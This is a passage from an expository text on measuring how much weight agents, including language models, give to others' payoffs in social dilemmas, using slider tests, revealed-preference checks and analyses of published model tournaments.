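We would expect the last row from an agent that returns good for good and bad for bad, as many people do. Describing such an agent takes a utility function with more terms than a single weight. The one in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) has a penalty for being behind, a penalty for being ahead, and a term for choosing as one would want both players to choose. An agent that loses at least 0.4 units of utility for each point by which it is ahead would cooperate with a known cooperator, since defecting would give it at most 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 3, which is no more than it gets by cooperating. It would still defect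 against a known defector.

Telling A what B did also tells A something about B, which may change the weight. Ackermann, Fleiß and Murphy (2013), in *Reciprocity as an Individual Difference*, studied how people's social preferences react to information about the recipient's intentions or past behavior. An experimenter can avoid this problem by telling A that a random device will choose B's move with a stated probability, which fixes q without revealing anything about B's character.

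An alternative is to measure beliefs, as Keiffer and Deutsch did by having subjects write down in every round what they expected the other player to choose. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), people alternated between choosing allocations and predicting someone else's choices, which gave separate estimates of their own preferences and their beliefs about others. On average, choosers weighted their own payoff about nine times as heavily as the other person's, so w was about 0.11. A third of them placed a negative weight on the other person's payoff. An agent with w = 0.11 would defect in the standard matrix whatever it believed.

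### From a weight to an angle

Griesinger and Livingston (1973) represented decomposed games geometrically. Each allocation is a point in a plane, with the amount for self on the horizontal axis and the amount for the other on the vertical axis. A person's motivational orientation is a direction in this plane, at an angle θ above the horizontal set by the relative weights on the two amounts. For any agent that places a positive weight on its own payoff, w = tan θ. A selfish agent has an angle of 0°, one with equal concern for both players has 45°, and one that values its lead over the other player has −45°. An agent that cares only about the other player has an angle of 90°, which corresponds to no finite w.

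The agent picks whichever point lies farthest in its direction. If the options form a circle, the chosen point lies in that direction from the center, so the tester can read off the angle.

The test that researchers now commonly use, the slider measure, replaces the circle with six straight lines. Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, asked people to mark their preferred allocation on each line, and scored the six choices as

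angle = arctan[(mean for other − 50)/(mean for self − 50)].

They call people with angles above 57.15° altruists, those between 22.45° and 57.15° prosocials, those between −12.04° and 22.45° individualists, and those below −12.04° competitive types. Here are the ends of the six lines and the choices of an agent with w = 0.5, with the amount for self first in each pair.

| Item | One end | Other end | Choice if w = 0.5 |
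|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85, 85 | 85, 15 | 85, 85 |
| 2 | 85, 15 | 100, 50 | 100, 50 |
| 3 | 50, 100 | 85, 85 | 85, 85 |
| 4 | 50, 100 | 85, 15 | 50, 100 |
| 5 | 100, 50 | 50, 100 | 100, 50 |
| 6 | 100, 50 | 85, 85 | 85, 85 |
| Mean | | | 84.2, 75.8 |

The score is arctan(25.8/34.2), or 37.1°, so the agent is prosocial. The tangent of 37.1° is 0.76, but the agent's weight w is 0.5. They differ because an agent that maximizes x + w·y always chooses one end of a line, so its score changes only when w passes a value at which it switches ends. Across the six items, the score changes in the following steps.

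| Welfare weight | Angle | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.43 | −16.3° | Competitive |
| −0.43 to 0 | −7.8° | Individualist |
| 0 to 0.41 | 7.8° | Individualist |
| 0.41 to 0.43 | 28.6° | Prosocial |
| 0.43 to 1 | 37.1° | Prosocial |
| 1 to 2.33 | 52.9° | Prosocial |
| Above 2.33 | 61.4° | Altruist |

An agent with w = 0.3 would therefore get the same score as one with w = 0.01, even though only the first would cooperate with a known defector in the standard matrix. Taking the tangent of a slider angle will usually give the wrong value for w. The angle is better suited to ranking agents or comparing them with human norms. A tester who needs the weight itself should offer choices at many exchange rates between the two payoffs.

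People often score between the steps, which indicates errors, indifference or another kind of utility function. Inequality aversion is hard to detect from the score, because a person who always minimizes the gap between the two payoffs scores 37.5°, almost the same as our agent with w = 0.5. Murphy and colleagues added nine optional items to separate equalizers from people who maximize the joint total. Of 79 people who chose prosocially throughout, 54% were closer to equalizing than to maximizing the joint total.

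The slider is a reliable psychological test. Among 46 people who took it twice, a week apart, the two angles had a correlation of 0.915, compared with 0.599 for an older test based on the circle. The choices of 98% of people were also transitive, meaning that none of these people preferred one kind of allocation to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. But among 100 other people, the slider's correlation with cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma was only 0.239. We should expect a weak correlation if beliefs about the partner also affect the choice to cooperate.

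The test may give a mildly prosocial score to an agent that has not understood the task, a flaw that matters more for machines than for people. An agent that picks the midpoint of every line allocates a mean of 80 to itself and 62.5 to the other person. This gives an angle of 22.6°, a sixth of a degree above the threshold for prosocial. Choosing at random produces the same means in expectation. *Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives*, an independent assessment with 88 students, confirmed the slider's high reliability but found that it sorts random responses into categories unevenly.

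### Testing whether there is a utility function at all

Every estimate of w assumes that a stable utility function produced the choices. Andreoni and Miller tested this assumption for giving in a 2002 paper, *Giving According to GARP*. They gave people a series of token budgets to divide with an anonymous recipient. They varied the price of giving, so a token was worth more to the recipient than to the giver in some budgets and less in others.

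An agent reveals a preference for allocation a over allocation b if it chose a when it could have afforded b, or if a chain of such choices leads from a to b. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), as stated in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026), rules out the agent also choosing b when a would have cost less than its budget. By Afriat's theorem, a finite set of choices satisfies GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function could have produced all of them.

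Suppose an agent has 20 to spend. In one budget, a point for itself costs 1 and a point for the other player costs 2, and it chooses 4 for itself and 8 for the other. In another budget the prices are reversed, and it chooses 8 for itself and 4 for the other, so it gives more when giving is more expensive. Each time, the allocation it rejected would have cost only 16. The agent has therefore revealed a strict preference for each allocation over the other, and no utility function that values money sensibly fits its choices. Economists measure how serious such a violation is with the cost-efficiency index, which is how far they would have to shrink the budgets to remove it, here to 80% of their size. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) warns that in borderline cases the index can equal one even though the choices violate the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP).

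Andreoni and Miller found that nearly all of their subjects chose consistently, or very nearly so. Some kept everything, some equalized the payoffs, and some gave to whoever gained more from a token. All three kinds of behavior satisfy GARP, so an agent can pass the test without being cooperative, but passing does mean that it makes sense to estimate the agent's preferences. For an agent with utility x + w·y, choices from the same budgets also give an estimate of w directly. If the agent must give up p points for the other player to gain one, it gives everything away when p is below w and keeps everything when p is above w, so its welfare weight w is the value of p at which it switches.

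Researchers have run similar tests on language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that models can look rational in some narrow domains and fragile in others, and that passing the tests is not evidence of a stable utility function. That caution seems right, because a model could be perfectly consistent on budget questions but follow a different rule when the same trade-off appears in a story.

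### Welfare weights of language models

The simplest decomposed game is the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum between themselves and another player. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) notes that any giving in this game is non-strategic because the recipient cannot respond. Its framework for testing language models repeats the game with neutral variations of the prompt to check whether a model's generosity stays consistent.

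Scores on the slider measure of social value orientation can change with the prompt and the order of the options. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, reports that earlier tests of social value orientation found mostly prosocial tendencies. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) gave the slider to eight models, including four from OpenAI's GPT-5 series. They asked each model either to choose as a participant or to predict a human participant's choice, and they listed the nine options for each item in the usual order or in reverse. Most models' scores differed only a little between the two prompts, but GPT-5.4 went from self-interested to prosocial when asked to predict. Reversing the options tended to lower the scores, although it raised GPT-5.4's. Both orders contained the same allocations,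 so an agent that chose by payoffs alone would have kept its score.

Saponara and colleagues also had the models play a centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to stop and take the larger share of a growing sum. They found no relation between a model's slider score and how it played by default. Three of the models mostly failed a comprehension test about the game, which may have hidden a relation, and all eight ran with reasoning switched off. But when the prompt gave a model a set of slider choices and told it to act accordingly, more prosocial choices generally made it less likely to stop, so the models could translate a social preference into play.

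Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, found a larger gap. They gave three models a battery of fifteen allocation tests, among them the slider and budgets like Andreoni and Miller's, and also had them play three social dilemmas of one to five rounds against scripted partners. The utility function they fitted includes a term

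(1 − a)·x + a·y,

along with terms for inequality and for effects on the environment. Dividing by 1 − a shows that the welfare weight is w = a/(1 − a). On the allocation tests, a was about one half for all three models, so w was about 1. In every game a was close to zero, and so was w.

Different beliefs about the partner probably don't explain the gap, because each game's prompt stated the rule the partner would follow. Hopes of future reward can't explain it either, because even in the last round the models earned more for themselves than their allocation choices predicted. The method could also detect altruism in games. When Abels and colleagues instructed models to value only their own payoff or only the other player's, the average estimates of a from the games were 0.05 and 0.93, respectively. A tester would have reported equal concern for others from the allocation tests alone, but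 almost none from the games alone.

Estimates from joint tasks need especially careful interpretation. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, paired copies of Llama 3.3 with different instructed attitudes to risk and had each pair choose repeatedly how far to venture for a reward. The average fitted partner weight was 0.21, compared with 0.34 for people in the same task, and 42% of the agents had a weight of zero or less. Because the two members of a pair always received equal shares of the result, neither could give up points to benefit the other. The weight therefore measures how far an agent accommodated its partner's attitude to risk, and it is not comparable with w in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

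### The weight as a degree of cooperation

Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, uses the welfare weight to define how cooperative an agent is. Let V₁ and V₂ be the expected payoffs of two agents, given both of their policies. An agent that puts weight α on the total V₁ + V₂, and weight 1 − α on its own payoff, maximizes

α(V₁ + V₂) + (1 − α)V₁ = V₁ + αV₂.

So α is the same quantity as w, restricted to values from 0 (full defection) to 1 (full cooperation). This range excludes spiteful agents and agents that value others above themselves. Baumann wants a scale instead of two categories because partial cooperation is often feasible when full cooperation is not. The agent he proposes estimates its partner's weight and adopts roughly the same weight, which is a graded form of tit for tat.

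Baumann suggests two ways to estimate a partner's weight. An agent can start with a probability distribution over the weight and update it by Bayes' rule after each action. Suppose it considers all weights from 0 to 1 equally likely and sees its partner cooperate once in the standard matrix. If the partner expected the agent to defect, the partner's weight is between 0.25 and 1, with a mean of 0.63. If it expected the agent to cooperate, the range is 0.67 to 1 and the mean is 0.83. Baumann acknowledges that working out how likely each action is at a given weight is very difficult in general. Alternatively, the agent can infer which partner weight would have produced the agent's own rewards. This requires no model of single actions, but a clumsy partner can look selfish. He left experiments with both methods to future work.

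He also mentions an alternative definition based on rewards, which measures an agent's cooperativeness by how much the other player can expect to receive, relative to what pure cooperation or pure defection would give. In the standard matrix, an agent that cooperates 60% of the time gives a cooperating partner 1.8 points on average, which is 60% of the way from 0 to 3. The agent would score 0.6 whether it was kind, careless or calculating. This score is much easier to compute than a welfare weight, but it measures the agent's effect on others, not its objective.

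### What choices cannot settle

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's rewards from its behavior. In a 2000 paper, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed that any observed behavior is consistent with many reward functions. For example, a reward function that gives every result the same value makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behavior. Ng and Russell had to add a rule for choosing among the candidates, such as preferring rewards under which the observed behavior beats the alternatives by a wide margin.

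The formula x + w·y avoids this problem by assuming that the agent isn't indifferent to its own payoff. If the formula is right, choices with many different trade-offs between x and y can bound w from above and below, as precisely as we like. Repeating the same choice a million times would only establish that w is above one threshold. If the formula is wrong, as it is for an agent that cooperates only with cooperators, more data will produce a precise estimate of a quantity that doesn't describe the agent.

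Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that the problem is worse for agents that may err. To explain behavior, we need both an objective and an account of how the agent turns its objective into actions. The six slider choices in the example could come from an agent that maximizes x + 0.5y. They could equally well come from an agent with the opposite preferences that always picks what it likes least, or from an agent with no preferences that follows a fixed rule. All three explanations also predict the same further choices, so more data can't tell us which is right. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the absurd explanations are about as simple as the sensible one. We therefore have to assume something about how the agent errs that we can't learn from its choices.

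Milder assumptions about error also change the estimate. Suppose an agent that gives its partner an even chance of cooperating cooperates in 70% of many separate one-shot games. A common model makes the log-odds of cooperating equal to k times the utility gained by it, where k measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. With q = 0.5 this gives

ln(0.7/0.3) = k(3.5w − 1.5).

If k is 1, w is 0.67, and if k is 5, w is 0.48, so a single cooperation rate can't determine both. Varying the payoffs makes it possible to estimate both, provided the agent's errors follow this model. Abels and colleagues face the same problem with more unknowns, since a low contribution in their games may reflect little concern for the partner, a failure to plan ahead, or a low value placed on future benefits.

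When reversing the list of options changes a model's slider score, a tester will naturally treat the change as error. This assumes that the model's objective doesn't depend on the order of the options. The assumption is reasonable, but the choices fit a preference for whichever option is listed first equally well.

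## Separating concern for others from self-interest and from error

Most records of play come from repeated games, in which a selfish player often has good reason to cooperate. An agent may also cooperate because it has misunderstood the game. Either agent's record can look just like that of an agent that gives positive weight to others' welfare. To tell the three apart, a tester needs situations in which they would choose differently.

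### When self-interest is enough

Let δ be the chance that another round follows the present one, and suppose B plays grim. If A cooperates throughout, it expects a total of 3/(1 − δ). If it defects now, it gets 5 and then 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ shows that cooperating is at least as good when

3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ 1/2.

Tit for tat punishes defection less than grim does, so it deters a selfish player only if the probability δ of another round is higher. A can defect once, cooperate while B retaliates, and then return to mutual cooperation. A then gets 5 and 0 over two rounds instead of 3 and 3. Cooperating throughout is at least as good for A when 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 2/3.

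An agent that cares about B cooperates at lower values of δ. If its utility is x + w·y, where x is its own payoff and y is B's, the same comparisons give thresholds of (2 − 3w)/(4 − w) against grim and (2 − 3w)/(3 − 2w) against tit for tat.

| Welfare weight | Smallest δ, partner plays grim | Smallest δ, partner plays tit for tat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
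| 2/3 or more | 0 | 0 |

If each match has a 10% chance of ending after every round, as in some of Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, δ is 0.9. Every agent in the table then cooperates with tit for tat in every round, so we can't identify an agent's row from these matches, however many we observe.

The tester can learn more by making another round less likely. In another of Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, GPT-4o mini nearly always cooperated although the chance of another round was only 25%. If it expected a partner like tit for tat, cooperation was worthwhile only if it valued the partner's payoff at least half as much as its own, so a selfish player that understood the game would have defected. GPT-4o mini may have cooperated out of concern for its partner, or because it failed to work out that such short matches favour defection.

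The thresholds also assume that A knows B's policy. Against a partner that always cooperates, a selfish player should defect no matter how long the game is likely to last.

### Games with a known end

According to the argument in the first section, selfish players should defect throughout when both know which round is the last. This argument requires each player to be certain that the other is selfish, and David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that a small doubt can be enough to defeat it. Suppose A thinks that B plays tit for tat with a small probability, p, and otherwise always defects. In a game of n rounds, A could defect throughout, or play tit for tat until the last round and then defect.

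| A's plan | If B plays tit for tat | If B always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Defect throughout | n + 4 | n |
| Tit for tat, then defect in the last round | 3n + 2 | n − 1 |

In a game of n rounds, the cooperative plan does 1 point worse if B is a defector and 2n − 2 points better if B plays tit for tat. It is better on average when p, the probability that B plays tit for tat, is above 1/(2n − 1). That threshold is 1/3 in a two-round game and 1/19 in a ten-round game.

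A selfish B can work this out too, so it has a reason to imitate tit for tat to keep A cooperating. Kreps and his co-authors proved that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on p but not on the length of the game. In a long game, two selfish players may therefore cooperate until shortly before the end. In another version of their model, each player suspects that the other might enjoy mutual cooperation, and a slight suspicion of this can lead selfish players to act as if they cared about each other.

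Cooperation in the early and middle rounds of a long game is weak evidence about a player's objectives, much weaker than cooperation in the last round.

### Asking the same person about both cases

In an ordinary game of fixed length, cooperation usually falls near the end, but the fall is hard to interpret. Some players planned from the start to defect then, and others may be reacting to a partner who has just defected. Reuben and Suetens (2011), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, designed an experiment to separate these two causes. Pairs played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with an uncertain end, and players chose what to do if the round was the last and what to do if it was not.

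An earlier version, *Revisiting Strategic versus Non-strategic Cooperation*, describes the game as sequential, with one player moving first and the other responding. The responder can base their choice on the first move, so they don't have to guess what their partner will do. The related working paper *Conditional Cooperation* predicts that a strong reciprocator will return cooperation whether or not the game continues, while a strategic player will return it only if the game continues. The predictions below add an unconditional cooperator.

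| Responder | First mover cooperated, game continues | First mover cooperated, last round | First mover defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | C | D | D |
| Strong reciprocator | C | C | D |
| Unconditional cooperator | C | C | C |

While a repeated game continues, strategic players and strong reciprocators are indistinguishable. Reuben and Suetens found that the most common motive for cooperation was strategic. In an earlier version of their study, which used two groups of subjects, strategic players' share of the decline in cooperation near the end of the game depended on how profitable cooperation was.

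The last-round column identifies people who cooperate without hope of a return, but it doesn't give the weight w they place on others' welfare. In the standard matrix, no single value of w fits the choices of a strong reciprocator, who cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors.

In 2014, Anna Dreber, Drew Fudenberg and David Rand compared how people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which random errors sometimes changed a player's move, with how much the same people gave away in a dictator game. People who gave more also cooperated more, but only when the payoffs were too unfavourable for selfish players to sustain cooperation. We would expect this from the thresholds above, since the welfare weight affects play only where self-interest doesn't already favour cooperating. Dreber and her colleagues concluded that people cooperate in repeated games mainly to maximise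 their own long-run payoffs.

### Cooperation by mistake

A selfish player that understands the game won't cooperate in the last round, but one that misunderstands it might. Economists have debated this possibility mostly for public goods games. Typically, four players each decide how many coins to put into a common pool, which the experimenter multiplies by 1.6 and divides equally. A player who contributes one coin gets 0.4 back, and the other three gain 1.2 between them. Each coin contributed therefore costs the player a net 0.6, so an agent that gives each of the others the same welfare weight should contribute if that weight is at least 0.6/1.2, or one half.

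People usually contribute something in public goods games, and many researchers take this as a sign of concern for others. James Andreoni tested this in 1995 by paying some subjects according to their rank in the group instead of their earnings. Contributing could not increase the group's total payout in this version, so he attributed the remaining contributions to confusion. He estimated that about three quarters of subjects were cooperative in the ordinary game, and that about half of these were confused about the incentives. In 2002 Daniel Houser and Robert Kurzban had people play with computers that made preset contributions, and attributed about half of all cooperation to confusion.

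Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West made a stronger claim in 2013. Some of their subjects were told nothing about other people and put coins into a "black box", which returned coins by a rule they did not know. They contributed about as much as subjects who played the ordinary game. When the researchers instead drew attention to how contributions benefited others, people contributed less.

In 2016 Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and West grouped 72 people with computers and asked them how much they would contribute for each level of contribution by the computers. With human groupmates, people typically fall into types such as conditional cooperators, who match what others give, and free riders, who give nothing. The same types appeared with computers, although nobody could have wanted to be fair to them. People who misunderstood how to maximise their earnings contributed more, and passing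 the usual comprehension questions did not guarantee that someone had understood.

The black-box result is weaker than it may look, because two averages can match for different reasons. People using a device whose workings they don't know have a reason to experiment that people who know the rules lack. Having people play with computers is a cleaner test, but some may contribute out of a habit of fairness carried over from games with humans, rather than out of confusion or concern for the computer.

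Defenders of social preferences made this second point with new data. In a 2024 paper, *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Guangrong Wang and colleagues gave subjects extra training and checked whether they knew which choice would earn them the most. The subjects contributed significantly more with humans than with computers, and the mix of contributor types differed between the two conditions. Wang and colleagues suggest that social norms explain much of what people gave to computers.

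The two sides disagree about how much of the cooperation is due to confusion, and the answer probably varies with how well the experimenter teaches the game. Both rely on the same control, a version of the game in which cooperating helps nobody. Someone testing a language model can also compare its play in the two versions. If the model cooperates equally often in both, its cooperation in the ordinary game is poor evidence of concern for others. Cooperating more often in the ordinary game is better evidence, although the model may also have learned from human writing that people treat computers and other people differently.

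### The last round in 25 language models

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), Felipe Affonso had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games, which produced 826,990 decisions. Ten of the games were cooperation games, including four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, one of them with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompts used neutral letters for the actions and showed the full history, the current round and the total number of rounds, so a model could tell when it had reached the last round.

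The models cooperated at very different rates, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, but were much more alike in games of coordination and strategic depth. Affonso attributes the shared competence to pretraining and the differences in cooperation mainly to how each developer trains its models afterwards. Rates also changed between generations, rising from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash and falling from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. The fall may partly reflect size, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time.

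These overall rates are not strictly comparable, because the models did not all face the same partners. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played one another, themselves and scripted strategies, with five trials for each pairing in each game. Nine frontier models played only scripted strategies, with one trial each. Claude Opus 4.6's partners had cooperated in the previous round 72% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5's partners. Some of that difference results from the models' own behavior, because reciprocating partners cooperate more with a model that cooperates. But the choice of partners probably accounts for part of the 30-point gap that Affonso reports between Anthropic's cheaper and frontier models.

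The table shows the percentage of cooperative moves in three of the ten rounds, averaged over games and partners.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
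| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro cooperated at nearly the same rate in round nine, but in the last round Claude cooperated in 56.9% of games and Gemini in none. People's cooperation in the last round of such games typically settles between 10% and 20%. The supplementary notes give only seven games for some frontier models, but the percentages imply more. Claude's 56.9% matches 41 games out of 72, which gives a Wilson interval of 45% to 68%. Gemini's figures fit 61 games, and no cooperation in 61 games gives an upper bound of 6%. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

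Affonso interprets Gemini's pattern as the reputation-building that Kreps and his co-authors described. The pattern looks like well-informed self-interest, because cooperating with tit for tat for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth earns 32 points, the most any policy can get against it. But last-round defection doesn't show that an agent places no value on its partner's payoff. In the standard matrix, an agent with w = 0.5 also defects if it expects its partner to cooperate.

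Affonso suggests that the Claude models that kept cooperating treat cooperation as a "terminal value", valuing it for its own sake. The averages fit at least as well with the explanation that Claude Opus 4.6 simply continued to play something close to tit for tat, as if the game were not about to end. Over all rounds and games, it cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner had defected. At those rates, it would cooperate about 57% of the time in round ten if about 59% of its partners had cooperated in round nine.

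A constant welfare weight explains this pattern poorly, as it does the behavior of strong reciprocators. Either a taste for reciprocity or a habit of copying the partner would fit. Choosing between them would first require last-round results broken down by game and partner. The current average even includes the El Farol bar game, in which players decide whether to visit a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't crowded, and neither choice is clearly cooperative.

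Affonso acknowledges that the models might not be inclined to apply backward induction, reasoning from the last round to earlier ones, when deciding whether to cooperate. This is a serious possibility, but defecting in round ten requires only the first step of that reasoning, noticing that the partner can no longer respond. Claude Sonnet 4.5's cooperation fell by almost half in the last round, so at least one of Anthropic's models seems to have responded to the approaching end. For the others, a tester could ask the model before its final move whether the partner will be able to react, then run the same game with a partner that gains nothing from cooperation.

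One-shot games would also help separate concern for others from self-interest. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models defect in one-shot dilemmas. If a model does this but cooperates in the last round of a long game, its cooperation probably depends on its partner's earlier moves rather than on valuing cooperation for its own sake.

Llama 3.3 70B's behavior is harder to explain by any objective. In Affonso's data, it cooperated 14.3% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 22.2% after its partner had defected. Yet it always chose to continue mutual cooperation when Pal and colleagues asked for its policy. Confusion could explain why it cooperated less after cooperation than after defection, but so could averaging across games. If Llama cooperated most in games where its partners often defected, the combined figures could show this pattern even if it reciprocated in every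 game.

### Reasoning text as evidence of motive

Most language models can write out their reasoning before they act, which seems to offer a direct way to learn why they cooperate. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models play copies of themselves in four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds. They varied how many past rounds each model could see, from none to eighty, and collected over 378,000 pieces of written reasoning.

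In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the visible history grew. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time with two rounds visible and 20.6% with eighty. Cooperation stayed high in the other ten combinations. To explain the difference, Liu and colleagues counted forward-looking terms in the models' reasoning, such as "future", "reputation" and "mutual benefit", and terms about history and risk, such as "betray", "retaliate" and "consistently". With eighty rounds visible, forward-looking terms made up 50% of the terms counted in the combinations that stayed cooperative and 34% in the others.

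Liu and colleagues treat this ratio as a measure of strategic intent, but it can't separate concern for others from self-interest, because a selfish player has good reason to think about the future and its reputation. The counts also don't reflect what a sentence means. In one example, Llama 4 Scout explained that it would keep cooperating because both players had "consistently" cooperated and the other might "retaliate" if it stopped. Both words count as history-following, though the model was giving reasons to cooperate for the sake of later rounds.

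The prompt is a further problem because it gave each model the goal of maximising its own total payoff in the long run, and said that another round would follow with 99% probability. With the payoffs in this Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish player gains by cooperating with either grim or tit for tat once that probability reaches one half. A model that writes that cooperation will increase its long-run payoff may just be following its instructions, so we can't tell from its text what it would have wanted without them.

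The text might still be informative if producing it affects what the model does. Liu and colleagues tested this by having the models answer without writing any reasoning. With eighty rounds visible, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 6.9% of the time in a trust game when it reasoned first and 100% of the time when it didn't. They conclude that explicit reasoning often makes the decline in cooperation worse. Their illustration uses the game in which reasoning reduced each model's cooperation most, but reasoning sometimes increases cooperation. In the public goods game, Gemma 3 12B cooperated 53% of the time with reasoning and never without it. Writing out reasons changes behaviour, but it is not obvious whether the model's behaviour with or without reasoning better reflects its objective, or whether it has a stable one.

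Two other experiments changed what the models saw or learned. In the first, Liu and colleagues kept eighty rounds of the trust game in the prompt but replaced all except the latest two with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Llama 3.3's cooperation rose from 6.9% to 97.4%, so the content of the history, not its length, caused most of the defection. We would expect a reciprocator to behave this way whether or not its reasons were selfish.

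Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 1,751 forward-looking explanations from the public goods game. With eighty rounds visible, its cooperation rose from 50.3% to 99.9% in that game and from 34.8% to 100% in the trust game, which it had not been trained on. They had selected the explanations by their style of reasoning, not the action taken, but 98% of them ended in cooperation. The model may have learned to think ahead or simply to cooperate, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't rule out the second possibility.

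Reasoning text is more useful for detecting errors. Before defecting in the trust game, Gemma 3 12B wrote that cooperating "guarantees" 10 points, but it brings 10 points only if the other player cooperates too, and 2 points otherwise. Such a mistake is a good reason not to treat the choice as evidence of an objective. Finding no mistakes is less informative, because a model may write very little. In the last round of one public goods game, GPT-OSS-20B's entire reasoning was a copy of the previous round's result.

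A tester can also infer a possible motive from a model's text and then check it against behaviour. Affonso found that Gemini 3 models often mentioned trust and reputation until round nine, then switched to words such as "strategic" and "defect" in round ten, when they stopped cooperating. Claude Opus 4.6 used the word "fairness" 4.7 times per thousand words, compared with 1.4 for Gemini 3 Pro. If Claude cooperates out of fairness to its partner, it should cooperate less with a scripted partner that it knows gains nothing from the points.

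## Scoring an outcome and crediting it to one agent

Payoffs are much easier to observe than motives, so a tester can measure how well things turned out without knowing why anyone cooperated. Dafoe and colleagues describe problems of cooperation as cases where agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. On this view, a natural score for an outcome is the share of the possible improvement that the agents achieved.

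### The welfare index and its alternatives

In the standard matrix, the players' joint payoff is 2 a round if both defect and 6 if both cooperate. The welfare index rescales it so that mutual defection scores 0 and mutual cooperation scores 1:

W = (x + y − 2)/4,

where x and y are the two players' average payoffs per round. Tit for tat and always defect earn 23 points between them in ten rounds, or 2.3 a round, so W is 0.075.

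The index is easy to misread as a rate of cooperation. If one player cooperates and the other defects, the total payoff is 5 and W is 0.75, although the cooperator gets nothing. Two players who each choose by coin toss average a total of 4.5 a round, which gives a W of 0.625, so a W of 0.6 is slightly worse than chance.

The sum also counts a point equally whoever receives it. A tester who objects to this could use the lowest payoff instead, or Nash welfare. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) defines Nash welfare as the product of the players' gains over their "disagreement points", baselines such as what each would get without an agreement. If the baselines are zero, Nash welfare is the product of the payoffs. For two players, taking the square root converts the product back into points.

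The table applies these functions to the four policies from the first section, each playing ten rounds against a co-player that defects only in round three. In every column, mutual defection scores 0 and mutual cooperation scores 1.

| Policy | Payoffs per round | Sum | Lowest payoff | Root of product | Root of product of gains over mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2.7, 3.2 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
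| Tit for tat | 2.9, 2.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Grim | 4.1, 1.1 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Always defect | 4.6, 0.1 | 0.68 | −0.45 | −0.16 | undefined |

The columns differ only in how they treat inequality, so tit for tat, whose match ended with equal payoffs, gets the same score in each. Always cooperate ranks first by every function except the lowest payoff, which puts tit for tat ahead. Grim's match looks fairly cooperative by the sum, but the co-player earned only 0.1 points a round more than it would have under mutual defection. Against always defect, the co-player earned less than that baseline, and Nash welfare is undefined when any player does. A tester should report such a case as a failure rather than omit it as missing data.

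No welfare function is best for every purpose. Mukobi and colleagues want one that rises whenever a change makes someone better off and nobody worse off. The sum of payoffs always does, but the lowest payoff may not, because it ignores gains to the better-off player, and the product of payoffs stays at zero as long as one player has nothing. Adding payoffs, however, makes sense only if they are in comparable units. If A's payoffs are in dollars and B's are in hours saved, changing the exchange rate between them can change the ranking of outcomes by sum but not by product of gains.

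Payoffs should also be averaged over the match before applying any function other than the sum. If two players take turns exploiting each other, each averages 2.5 points, and scoring the match by the lower average gives 0.75. Scoring each round by its lower payoff gives the same match −0.5, because that payoff is always zero.

### Measures for larger games

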